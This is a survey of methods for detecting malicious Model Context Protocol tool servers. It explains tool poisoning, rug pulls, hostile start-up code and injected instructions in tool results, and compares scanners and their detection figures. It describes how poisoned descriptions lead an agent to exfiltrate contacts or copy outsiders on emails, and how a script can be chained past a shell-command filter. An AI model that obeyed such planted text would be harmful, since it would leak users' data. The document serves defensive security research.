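# Static and dynamic analysis for detecting malicious agent tool servers

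## What tool servers are and how they can do harm

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions to call, such as searching a database or sending an email. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to act outside the conversation. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, and people often call them MCP servers. Before MCP, developers had to connect each service to each AI application by hand, as Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

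The standard spread fast. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement from the project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone can publish a server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 16,000 public servers by August 2025, most of them made by community developers. Anthropic's own directory lists over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

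Connecting to a server usually means running a stranger's code or sending data to a stranger's machine. Researchers use static and dynamic analysis to find harmful servers. Static analysis means examining a server's source code, metadata or configuration without calling its tools. Dynamic analysis means running the server, calling its tools and recording what it does, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage untrusted code can do.

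### From start-up to response

The host is the application, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, that runs the language model and connects it to tool servers. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to handle the connection to each server. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the conversation history stays with the host by design, and a server should receive only the context it needs.

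A local server runs on the user's machine, as a process that the host starts. A hosted (or remote) server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation gives as examples a file-system server (local) and the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring company (hosted).

With a local weather server, the whole process goes roughly like this:

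1. The user adds an entry to the host's configuration file. It holds the command that launches the server, plus any arguments and environment variables. (For a hosted server the entry is little more than a web address.)
2. The host runs the command. The server's start-up code loads its libraries and opens the connection.
3. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments the tool takes. Together these are the tool metadata.
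4. The host pools the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model to read.
5. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model picks a tool on the strength of its metadata and writes the arguments.
6. The client sends a `tools/call` request. The server runs the function behind that name and returns a result, often plain text.
7. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

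Older papers and scanners include an opening handshake between steps 2 and 3. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed it, and each request is now self-contained.

The process has two weaknesses. First, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of the approval step to whoever builds the host. Second, a server can change its tool list at any time. It can notify clients of the change, but these notifications are optional and may not arrive. This makes possible a rug pull, in which a harmless server becomes harmful after the user has approved it. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), a server that the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or data access without new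 approval.

### Where harm can sit

The networking company Cisco has published a hypothetical example in which a tool is described as validating email addresses but sends the user's entire address book to an outside server. The cause of the theft could be in any of five places.

The malicious part of a tool server could be its configuration entry. The launch command might itself do the damage, or it might give the server access to far more of the disk than a tool such as an email validator needs. Users often copy this entry from a web page without reading it closely, and a Model Context Protocol proposal on client security lists repositories, documentation and social media as channels through which harmful entries can spread. As Zhao and colleagues point out, most hosts relaunch every configured server each time they start, and some configurations fetch the newest version of the server at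 each launch. An attacker can then carry out a rug pull by publishing a malicious update to a server that users have already installed.

The malicious code could sit in the server's start-up routine, which runs before the model calls any tools. The address book might be gone before the user validates any addresses. Local servers run with the same privileges as the client, according to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, so without a sandbox little prevents this. Malicious start-up code also makes a local server harder to inspect safely, because the usual way to get the tool list is to launch the program, which runs that code.

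The tool code is the obvious place. The function checks the address, then reads the contacts and sends them off.

The attack could be in a tool's metadata rather than its code. The description might instruct the model to collect the user's contacts and pass them to the tool's function as an argument, so the function only has to receive them. Hiding instructions to the model in tool metadata is called tool poisoning.

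Last, it could be in the tool's response. The model reads the result of a call just as it reads the tool's description, and the result can contain instructions about what to do next. The server's author may be innocent in this case, because a tool that fetches web pages will also fetch a page that an attacker has written for the model to read.

An attack can use several of these places at once. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, mapped 19 routes by which planted content can lead to harm, and combined each with six goals, such as data theft and ransomware, to build 114 malicious test servers. Attacks that spread their logic over several components often had higher success rates than attacks that used one. A scanner that inspects each component separately can miss such attacks, since each component can look harmless on its own.

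### Why a description can do damage

A language model reads a tool's description each time it considers what to do, so the description continues to affect the model's behavior after installation. A false description of an ordinary software package may trick somebody into installing it, but has hardly any effect on what the program does afterward. Huang and colleagues point out that a malicious tool server can therefore compromise a machine without executing any malicious code of its own. Its text steers the model into misusing the file access or command execution that the host already provides. Reviewing only the server's code would not reveal this attack.

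Pooling tools from several servers in one registry increases the risk. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which one server's description changes how the model uses a different, trustworthy server's tools. It also notes that the model receives the full description while the host's interface shows the user a simplified version.

In their experiments, tool poisoning succeeded in 64% of attempts, averaged over five models. The success rate ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute Llama's low rate mainly to its weakness at using tools rather than to any ability to recognize the attack. All five models are old by now, so the results are better evidence that tool poisoning works than of how often it works today.

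The specification requires clients to distrust tool annotations (optional hints about how a tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server. But a host cannot simply discard tool descriptions, because the model needs some description to know what a tool is for.

### What directories and users catch

The directories where people find servers do not always screen out suspect ones. In 2025, Song and colleagues submitted a deliberately suspect server to three of them: Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The server offered a weather tool whose code called a function standing in for a malicious one, and its README file openly said that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three directories accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

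The label was arguably true, since the stand-in function did no harm and a scanner looking for harmful behaviour would have found none. It is more damning that no check at any of the three directories stopped a project whose README described it as a simulated attack. This was only one server, though, and the directories may have tightened their checks since. A more lasting problem is that they link to a project's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, instead of hosting its code, so the author can change the code after any review.

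Users did not do much better. The same researchers built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. Even after learning that four were malicious, eight participants could not identify any, and only one found all four. That participant, a developer with a security background, said that in everyday use they checked the first couple of approval prompts and then approved everything by default. Most of the 20 worked or studied in software or research, so the general public would probably do worse.

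So there is a job for automatic scanners. What exactly they should be looking for is less obvious than it sounds.

### Capability, vulnerability and malice

Suppose a server contains a function that takes a file path and deletes whatever it finds there.

A capability is something a server is able to do, whether or not anyone abuses it. For example, a disk-cleaning server whose description reads "permanently deletes any file you name" has the capability to delete files, and users installed it for that purpose. (The protocol's own documents use "capability" differently, for the features that a server declares it supports.)

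The same function could also appear in a server that is documented as deleting files only in a temporary folder. If the author meant to check that each path lies inside that folder but forgot, a confused or manipulated model can delete the user's photographs. An unintentional flaw like this is a vulnerability.

If the author instead left the check out on purpose and wrote a description that steers the model towards the user's documents, the server is malicious. The code that deletes the file is the same in all three cases, and a forgotten check looks just like one omitted deliberately. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs information beyond the function itself, above all an account of what the server is supposed to do.

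Many scanners don't clearly distinguish these cases. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that searches servers for capabilities such as reading files or executing commands. In one scenario, a developer has written a server that reads local financial reports. The tool rates the file reading as high risk and recommends restricting which folders the server can reach. That is sensible advice for whoever deploys the server, but the rating is a false alarm if read as a warning of malice. In sandbox runs of nine deliberately insecure practice servers, the one built to demonstrate outdated packages got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, as the one built to demonstrate malicious tools.

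Other studies focus on one of the three. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) measures capability because an attacker could chain honest tools together. Its framework sorts public tools by the risky things they can do, then runs them to confirm it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers honest mistakes, with a dataset of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) falls between capability and vulnerability. Its scanner infers the narrowest file access each tool needs, then tests whether the tool will return the contents of files outside that boundary. Counts of risky or vulnerable servers in these studies don't measure how many servers are malicious.

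The email validator shows why the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A legitimate validator may well open a network connection to check that an address's domain exists, and a legitimate contacts tool has to read the address book. Neither capability is suspicious by itself, but a tool that sends out contacts it had no need to read is probably stealing them. Static analysts can look for that flow with data-flow analysis, which traces through code how data from one place, such as a file, can reach another, such as a network call. Dynamic analysts can put a fake address book in the sandbox, call the tool and check whether it sends out any of the contacts.

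### Measuring a detector

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of the malicious servers tested that the detector flags. Both need reading alongside the base rate, the share of all servers examined that are in fact malicious, and for MCP servers the base rate seems to be very low. Huang, Zhao and colleagues ran their detector on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces and found two malicious ones, or about 0.12%. (The true share could be higher, since no detector catches everything.)

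On a test set of 100 malicious servers and 100 honest ones, a detector with a recall of 90% that wrongly flags 1% of honest servers produces 90 correct alerts and one false one, for a precision of 99%. In a directory of 10,000 servers of which 10 are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector catches nine of the ten but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest servers. Only nine of its roughly 109 alerts are correct, a precision of about 8%. Readers can therefore learn very little about alerts in a real directory from a precision figure measured on a half-malicious test set, unless the testers also report how often the detector flags honest servers.

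## The case for scanning tool descriptions and configuration

Metadata scanning is the part of static analysis that checks a server's tool metadata and configuration, but not the code behind them. Zhao and colleagues point out that the metadata steers the model, which cannot verify it and so generally accepts it. This makes the metadata an obvious place to look for attacks aimed at the model.

CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* describes an attack contained entirely in a tool's description. An agent has two tools from different servers, one that sends email and one that calculates statistics. A line in the statistics tool's description leads the model to copy an outsider into certain emails. The model does this through the email tool, which nobody has tampered with, and it doesn't need to call the statistics tool.

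Metadata is also easy to check because it is short and every server returns it in the same format, whatever language the server is written in. A source-code analyser needs separate support for each language. Huang and colleagues' capability-searching tool, mcp-sec-audit, reads Python code but not JavaScript. Hosted servers must return their metadata too, even though their code stays on someone else's machine.

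Scanning descriptions and configuration is also fast. *MCP-Scan* (2025), a developer's notes on one such scanner, gives about three seconds for a whole configuration. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner in which a language model also reads the source code, took around ten minutes and $0.50 per scan when Zhao and colleagues tested it. At that rate, checking the 16,000 servers that were public in August 2025 would cost about $8,000 and take one machine 111 days. A large directory could manage that, but a user who wants to connect a server now probably won't wait ten minutes.

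### How a metadata scan works

The scanner in those notes is mcp-scan, which the security company Invariant Labs released in April 2025. The software-security company Snyk now maintains it under the name agent-scan. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) and Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* describe the original procedure, which has four steps:

1. **Get the tool list.** The scanner finds the configuration files of hosts such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions.
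2. **Look for hidden instructions.** It runs some checks on the user's machine and sends tool names and descriptions to a model on the company's servers. A prompt injection (text meant to take control of the model) counts as an error, and so does a description that interferes with the agent's course of action. Words such as "crucial" or "important" only produce a warning.
3. **Compare the servers with each other.** A description that refers to another server's tool counts as an error, because servers ought to be self-contained. The scanner also looks for "toxic flows", combinations of harmless tools that an attacker could chain together. One example is a tool that fetches web pages, a tool that reads private files and a tool that posts messages in public.
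4. **Store a hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and practically any edit to the text changes it. The scanner keeps one for each tool and compares it at the next scan, so it can warn of a possible rug pull.

Reviewing servers one at a time can't replace the third step, because toxic flows and CrowdStrike's attack are visible only when someone looks at the installed servers together.

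Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The simplest approach is to search for suspicious phrases. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of how MCP servers change over time, uses 31 patterns for eight kinds of threat. Its tool-poisoning patterns match, for example, text that tries to override earlier instructions or tells the model to hide actions from the user. The patterns need exceptions, because a description that warns the model never to treat some text as an instruction uses nearly the same words as an attack.

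The alternative is to have a model judge the description as a whole. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) compared four trained classifiers, and two did well, BERT (a small language model) and SVC (a simpler statistical method). The study found no single feature that marks a description as malicious, only the overall context. If that's right, a longer list of suspicious words won't solve the problem.

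Snyk has since changed what its scanner reports. Version 0.6 replaces the error codes with scored risks, according to the copy of the project's README in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for its enterprise product, lists five risks in a server's behaviour. Each is scored from 0 to 1,000 and triggers an alert at 600 by default. Two concern manipulation of the model. The other three (exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and destructive capabilities) apply to many legitimate servers. None of the five covers changed definitions, so anyone who relies on the fourth step should check that their version still performs it.

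### Scanners that start the server

mcp-scan gets a local server's tool list by launching the server, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scanner has seen a word of the metadata. The scanner's page on PyPI, the main directory of Python packages, nevertheless says that it "statically scans" installed servers. This is accurate in the sense that the scanner doesn't call any tools, but a user could easily take it to mean that nothing runs.

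Jonathan Santilli, a developer who used to work at Snyk, reported the problem to the company in February 2026. He writes in *Execute First, Ask Never* that version 0.4.3 of agent-scan ran every command in a configuration file without showing it or asking permission, and by default hid whatever the server printed. A cautious user who scanned a suspicious file before using it would have run the commands they were worried about. In April Snyk closed the report as an accepted risk, arguing that its main command-line tool also executes code from the projects it checks. Santilli objected that people use agent-scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. The next day Snyk reopened the report and agreed to add a consent prompt.

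Santilli was right about this. People scan a stranger's configuration to decide whether to trust it, whereas they usually already trust their own projects when they check them.

Snyk now warns in its README that scanning executes the configured commands, and it recommends a sandbox for untrusted ones. According to TypingMind's copy, the prompt in version 0.6 also covers hosted servers, and background scans skip local servers unless an administrator overrides this. A prompt is only a partial fix because it shows the launch command, which may just name a package, and users can't tell from the name what the package's start-up code does. Some users will also approve everything by default, as one experienced developer in Song and colleagues' study admitted to doing.

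There are ways to avoid starting the server on the user's machine, but each gives up something:

- **Use a catalogue.** Snyk's enterprise product matches local servers against a catalogue of servers that the company has already assessed. A server outside the catalogue gets no risk assessment, and a newly published malicious server is likely to be outside it.
- **Read published files.** Chak, in *Snyk scans your MCP servers by running them*, describes a competing scanner, Bawbel, that reads manifests and never starts anything. Chak, who writes for Bawbel, concedes that it can't detect behaviour that appears only when the server runs. It also needs a manifest to read.
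- **Extract the descriptions from source code.** Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, took this approach. Lusk's scanner downloaded the code of 1,304 servers and got through parsing and scanning for 1,139 of them. This requires the source code and a parser that can handle it, so the advantage of a uniform format is lost.
- **Start the server in a sandbox.** This is the safest way to get the real tool list, but by then the user has already built much of what dynamic analysis needs.

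The scan takes only three seconds partly because it skips a precaution. It's reasonable for checking servers already running on the machine, but poorly suited to vetting a new one.

### How many malicious servers do metadata scanners catch?

Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard on them. mcp-scan flagged four, all with poisoned tool descriptions.

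The table groups 11 of the 12 kinds by where the harm is located. Besides tools, the test servers could offer resources (data for the model to read) and prompts (templates for the user to pick). AI-Infra-Guard also did poorly on the remaining kind, harmful output from prompts.

| Where the harm sits | mcp-scan | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Code (start-up, tools, resources, prompts) | 0 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
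| Configuration | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Output of tools and resources | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Metadata (server, tools, resources, prompts) | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

mcp-scan caught four of the 120 servers, but that figure understates its performance because 70 of them did their harm through code or output, which it largely did not check. It caught four of the ten servers with poisoned tool metadata, its specialty, which is still a poor result.

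The metadata row is more worrying for the whole approach. AI-Infra-Guard used a language model to read the files, and it detected nearly all of the malicious code but less than a quarter of the malicious metadata. One likely reason is that harmful metadata doesn't always contain a hidden command. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests health data, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions, which many human readers would also accept.

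These numbers are dated, however, because AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A newer model would probably read misleading text better. The test was also smaller than it looks because the generator built the servers from a limited set of parts. For instance, it had only five malicious launch commands, so the ten configuration attacks weren't independent tests.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that using pattern matching to scan descriptions when a host registers a tool rejects fewer than half of the study's attack scenarios. It recommends combining the scan with human approval of every new or changed description.

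Huang and colleagues report a much better figure for mcp-sec-audit. They ran it on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools based on 45 real MCP servers. The program searches for keywords and patterns listed in a rulebook, assigns each match to a category and adds the matches up into a risk score. It flagged 367 samples, or 74.7%, though the same passage also gives a detection rate of 100%.

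Both figures describe the same run. The program detected 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. The other 124 had no explicit indicators for it to match, and excluding them leaves 367 out of 367, or 100%. That 100% means only that the keyword search finds samples containing its keywords. Attackers can avoid those keywords, so 74.7% is the figure to use.

Even 74.7% is generous, because 380 of the program's 663 matches were for capabilities such as writing files or opening network connections. Only 283 were for kinds of manipulation, such as hidden instructions or interference with the order of tool calls. A harmless file editor could trigger the file-writing rule just as easily, and Huang and colleagues report no harmless samples that would show how often this happens. Although the benchmark consists of attacks, the program rated 92.3% of the samples low risk and the rest medium, so a user who acted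 only on high ratings would have blocked none of them.

### What the scanners flag on real servers

In April 2026 Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran two scanners on 33 public servers, which had 433 tools between them. One was Cisco's mcp-scanner, which matched 27 patterns in the tools' metadata. Cankurt then reviewed every match:

| Verdict on the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Real concern | 6 |
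| Ordinary instruction about which tool to call first | 8 |
| Function that the server openly exists to provide | 10 |
| Plain error | 3 |

One rule mistakenly treated the word "name" in a project-management tool's description as a sign of stolen personal data. Another reported script injection because a description mentioned that the tool removes scripts.

The six real concerns were all risky capabilities, such as searching the whole disk or running arbitrary database commands, rather than hidden instructions. One of the six, a database tool, also appears in the audit as a false positive, so the count could be five. Counting all six, about 22% of the alerts were worth a user's attention. None exposed a malicious server, though the 33 servers may not have included one.

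The other scanner, mcp-scan, exposed a problem with hashing. Of its 37 findings, 33 were warnings, one for every server, that tool definitions had changed between two consecutive requests. Cankurt judged all 33 harmless and attributed them to routine reloading of configuration. A warning that appears for every server can't distinguish a rug pull from a harmless change. Hashing is useful only if honest definitions mostly stay the same, or if the scanner shows users what changed so that they can judge the new text.

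Pattern matching can be less noisy than this. After Lusk tuned a set of rules on 50 servers, the rules for hidden instructions flagged only seven of the 1,139 servers scanned. Lusk checked all seven by hand and confirmed none as tool poisoning. Two were security tools whose descriptions quoted the phrases they search for, and another was a deliberate test case. The false alarm rate was about 0.6%, and a directory could easily review seven alerts.

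Lusk concludes that nobody is exploiting tool poisoning yet, but the scan can't establish this because pattern rules miss many poisoned descriptions, as the tests on malicious servers show. The scan does suggest that obvious poisoning is rare in public servers. Most of the descriptions a metadata scanner checks will therefore be honest, so its false positive rate matters at least as much as its detection rate.

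Checking configuration is easier, since many of the checks look for facts rather than intentions. Cankurt later ran a third scanner, mcp-audit, on ten hosted servers. It flagged seven for having no authentication. Four were open to anyone, while the other three required a login that their configuration didn't mention. In two code repositories, it also found settings that launch servers as soon as a user tells a coding agent to trust the folder. It made at least one clear mistake, flagging an official MCP server as an impostor with a lookalike name. A missing login is a vulnerability, but it is weak evidence that the author means harm.

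### A harmless description with harmful code

Suppose the email validator in Cisco's hypothetical example steals data through its code. The tool is described as checking whether an email address is valid, and its schema takes an address. The text contains no hidden instructions or references to another server's tools, and the launch command can be ordinary. A metadata scanner will pass it. A better language model wouldn't help, because the evidence isn't in anything the scanner reads. The host won't catch it either, because under common MCP implementations, as Zhao and colleagues note, neither the host nor the model can see the code inside a tool.

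Hashing fails here for the same reason. If the developer of an honest validator adds the theft in a later update and leaves the description alone, the description's hash stays the same. A configuration scanner can warn that an entry doesn't fix the server's version, so an update could arrive unnoticed. mcp-audit gave such warnings across Cankurt's 33 servers, but they were of little use because those servers normally ship without a fixed version. Somebody has to read the validator's code or run it to find out whether it touches the address book.

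## The case for reading source code without running it

Reading the validator's code is the safer option because none of it runs. An analyst can download the files, find the line that opens the address book and see where the contacts go next. mcp-scan lacks this safety advantage because it launches local servers.

Source code also shows behavior that occurs only in unusual circumstances. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text-editing server with a tool for viewing files. If the tool receives the path of a folder, it builds a shell command from that path with hardly any checking, so an attacker who controls the path can make it run other commands. A tester who opened only a few files would never reach that line, but anyone who reads the function can see it. Reading the code can also reveal a theft that happens only under certain conditions.

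Reading code also takes little time. mcp-sec-audit, the capability-searching tool from Huang and colleagues, checked a test tool in under two seconds, and Hou and colleagues scanned 15,452 repositories for a single study. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCP-in-SoS* that nobody can audit thousands of independently written servers by hand, but static analysis can screen them at scale because it doesn't execute anything. A directory could check every server before anyone installs it, and each alert can give reviewers the file name and line number.

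All of this assumes the analyst has the code that actually runs, in a language the scanner can parse. The scanner also has to distinguish dangerous lines from ordinary ones, and methods differ a lot in how they do this.

### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest method is to search the code for risky operations. mcp-sec-audit searches Python code with the same rulebook that it applies to descriptions. The rulebook weights each family of capabilities, such as running commands or writing files, by severity, so some matches add more to the risk score. Huang and colleagues tested it on a malicious tool they had written for the test, which ran commands, handled files and used the network. mcp-sec-audit found all three capabilities and scored the tool 42.5 out of 100, a medium risk.

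In the email validator, rules like these would flag the line that opens the address book and the line that contacts an outside server. They would also flag a legitimate tool that reads contacts and uses the network for something else, because they match each line separately and can't show whether the tool sends the contacts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can raise such false alarms and can miss disguised or indirect calls.

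A dangerous line in a script that no tool uses matters much less, because the model can't reach it, so it helps to know which lines belong to a tool. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) built MCPInspect, a scanner based on Semgrep, a widely used program that matches patterns in code. MCPInspect works out which functions in a repository are MCP tools and which other functions they call, then checks whether Semgrep's alerts fall inside them.

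Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries, but they scanned code only from the four registries that link to projects hosted elsewhere. MCPInspect reported 833 vulnerable servers in those four registries, ranging from 1.2% to 4.4% of the servers it could process in each. Li and Gao read the code of 41 of the reported servers and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. They counted an alert as correct if a tool's argument reached a dangerous operation without any check. A separate keyword search of the descriptions found 18 suspicious servers, most of them deliberate demonstrations.

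### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis can answer that question, by checking whether data from a source, such as a file, reaches a sink, an operation that could do harm with it. To look for theft in the validator, an analyst would choose the address book as the source and network requests as the sink. The analysis then goes roughly like this:

1. The tool reads the address book into a variable, and the analyser marks the variable.
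2. The tool puts the contacts into a larger object, such as a message, so the analyser marks that as well.
3. The tool passes the message to a helper function in another file. The mark carries over to the helper's parameter.
4. The helper sends the message to an outside server. Marked data has reached a sink, and the analyser reports the whole path.

This improves on keyword matching because a benign validator that sends only the domain it is checking produces no such path, even though it uses the network.

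On MCP servers, the analyser first has to find out where each tool begins. Developers register tools in many different ways, and often one central function receives every call and hands it on to the right piece of code. Hou and colleagues built an analyser, MCP-BiFlow, that recognises ten ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call to it. They tested it and four other scanners on 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers:

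| Scanner | Vulnerabilities found (of 32) |
|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| CodeQL | 1 |

CodeQL, GitHub's analyser for querying code as if it were a database, is powerful, but it came last because its standard queries don't recognise where an MCP tool takes its input. In a separate test on real servers, MCP-BiFlow's own confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287 when the researchers removed the step that locates the tools.

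The test on 32 vulnerabilities included no code without vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often MCP-BiFlow raises false alarms. On the 15,452 repositories, the tool produced 549 groups of similar candidate findings. Reviewers had to check all 549 manually, and they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected 431 candidates. Hou and colleagues caution that the share confirmed isn't a direct estimate of precision, because they applied strict criteria before reporting anything to developers. In the first round of review, the most common reason for rejecting a candidate was that the user's input didn't actually control where a request went.

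MCP-BiFlow would probably miss the theft of the address book. It checks whether a tool's arguments reach dangerous operations and whether outside or sensitive data reaches the tool's response. The stolen contacts instead go from a file to the network. An analyst could add that combination to a data-flow analysis, but MCP-BiFlow omits it because its design assumes that the server's author is honest and that the attacker can only supply input.

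Deeper analysis doesn't necessarily make alerts more useful. Kumar and colleagues ran CodeQL and Joern on 222 Python repositories of MCP servers, and also ran Cisco's scanner on some of them. Joern combines a program's syntax, order of execution and data dependencies in one searchable graph. The researchers found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 repositories (86%). Alerts this common are useful to developers fixing their code, but they hardly help a user choose between servers.

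### Comparing code with its description

A contacts-backup tool is supposed to send the user's address book to another machine. Data-flow analysis would report the same path for it as for the malicious validator. Only the tools' stated purposes differ, so the scanner also has to analyze their descriptions.

Cisco's mcp-scanner has a mode that analyses a tool's source code without running it. According to Cisco's *MCP Scanner* documentation, this mode adds to the scanner's usual checks, which use pattern rules, a language model acting as judge and Cisco's own inspection service, together or separately. In source-code mode, Cisco says, the scanner treats all of a tool's parameters as untrusted and traces where they go across functions and files. It then gives a language model the extracted behaviour and the tool's documentation, and the model looks for operations that the documentation doesn't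 account for.

Rules and a language model each make up for a weakness in the other. Rules can't judge whether a network call is appropriate, while a model working alone can overlook a subtle path or invent one that doesn't exist. With the validator, the model would see that the tool claims to check an address but reads the whole address book and sends it away. It should flag the validator and let the backup tool pass, but Cisco's announcement gives no test results.

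Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a static scanner called DCIChecker in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They define a tool as inconsistent if its function differs from the one described, or if it has any effect on its environment that the description doesn't disclose. DCIChecker gathers the tool's main function, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations. A language model then compares this code with the description.

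The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. On 400 real tools, it caught only 47% of the inconsistent ones when asked whether code and description were consistent. When asked whether the two were *in*consistent, it caught all of them, but 21% of its alerts were wrong. DCIChecker therefore asks both questions and, if the answers differ, has the model weigh the two explanations against each other. This gave 96% precision and 97% recall.

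The recall figure is too high for real use because of how the researchers chose the 400 tools. Half were tools that DCIChecker had flagged and half were tools that it had passed, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were actually inconsistent. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools that it passed, DCIChecker missed around 380 and its recall is closer to 83%. (This is a rough estimate, since it rests on five tools.)

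Undisclosed data leakage is the type of inconsistency closest to the validator. Shi and colleagues made 40 examples of it by altering honest tools, and DCIChecker caught all 40. Snyk's agent-scan, which looks mainly at descriptions, caught five of them.

The comparison seems to work, but honest servers also fail it. Mismatches between code and description are too common to be suspicious on their own. DCIChecker found them in 775 of 2,214 Python servers (35%) and in 1,907 of 19,200 individual tools (just under 10%). The most common problem, at 35% of cases, was a description that promises more than the code delivers. One tool advertised weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, a mistake that would annoy users without stealing anything from them.

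About a quarter of the cases were undisclosed side effects, and some of these look much more like theft. One tool's description mentions converting local PDF files but not uploading them to an outside service, which the code also does. Another tool, which is supposed to repeat a message, adds a secret key to its reply. The PDF tool's author may have forgotten to mention the upload or thought it obvious. The author's intent can't be determined from the code, but the user's document leaves the machine either way.

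If 0.12% of servers are malicious, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues found, almost 300 servers would have a mismatch for every malicious one. This ratio is rough because the two studies used different collections of servers. But a directory that treated every mismatch as an attack would mostly flag non-malicious servers with poor documentation.

### Two harmless tools that are dangerous together

Suppose a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands. The second tool rejects any command containing certain words, such as the delete command. An attacker who can influence the model can have it write a script containing the forbidden operation and then run that script. The command that runs the script contains only the script's name, so it passes the check, which doesn't cover the script's contents.

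This example comes from *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary data-flow analysis has trouble with it because the analyser follows data along calls in the source code, and neither tool calls the other. Data passes between them, through the file on disk, only when a model or a user invokes one after the other. Someone who reviewed each function separately could reasonably approve both.

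Zha and colleagues built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, to look for such combinations within a single server. It works as follows:

1. **Match tools to functions.** The scanner searches the code for places that register a tool, and a language model proposes the function behind each tool name. SCAN-MCP accepts a proposal only if it can find that function in the project's own code and the surrounding code ties it to the tool. It couldn't match about 11% of the 90,200 tools in the full collection and left them out.
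2. **Cut out the relevant code.** For each tool, it extracts the function and any of the project's other functions that it calls, directly or indirectly. This extract is called a slice.
3. **Propose flows inside each tool.** The model lists the slice's sources and sinks, citing the code for each, and suggests how data could get from one to the other. Filters remove proposals that lack supporting evidence in the code.
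4. **Build a graph between tools.** The model considers every ordered pair of tools and judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create the conditions for it to work. If so, SCAN-MCP draws an arrow between them. It then follows the arrows from tools that accept untrusted input to tools that can do damage, through at most four tools.
5. **Write a test.** For each surviving candidate, the model proposes a series of calls and a visible effect that they should have, such as a new file. The result is a report.
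6. **Confirm by hand.** An analyst makes the calls in a sandbox and counts the report as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurs.

The sixth step runs the server only to check the scanner's results. The researchers used this step on a sample and produced the rest of their reports without running anything.

In the writing-and-running example, the fourth step adds the missing connection between the two tools, which is that the first can create a file that the second can execute. The number of pairs of tools grows quickly, from 72 for a server with nine tools to 462 for one with 22, but most servers have fewer than ten tools. Matching tools to functions for the whole collection would cost an estimated $631, not including the later steps, and take one machine ten and a half days.

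SCAN-MCP could well propose the validator's theft in its third step, because its list of operations includes reading files and making network requests. But it doesn't check data flows against the tool's stated purpose, so it could also report the contacts-backup tool for the same reason.

### How SCAN-MCP compares with other scanners

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP and four alternatives on the same 100 servers, chosen at random to reflect the mix of directories and programming languages. One alternative was an unaided language model, the same one that does most of SCAN-MCP's reasoning, working directly on the repositories. Each cell in the table gives confirmed findings over reported ones:

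| Scanner | Single tools | Combinations of tools | All findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105/130 | 19/20 | 124/150 | 83% |
| Unaided model | 58/118 | 6/8 | 64/126 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70/191 | 0/0 | 70/191 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 27/141 | 0/0 | 27/141 | 19% |
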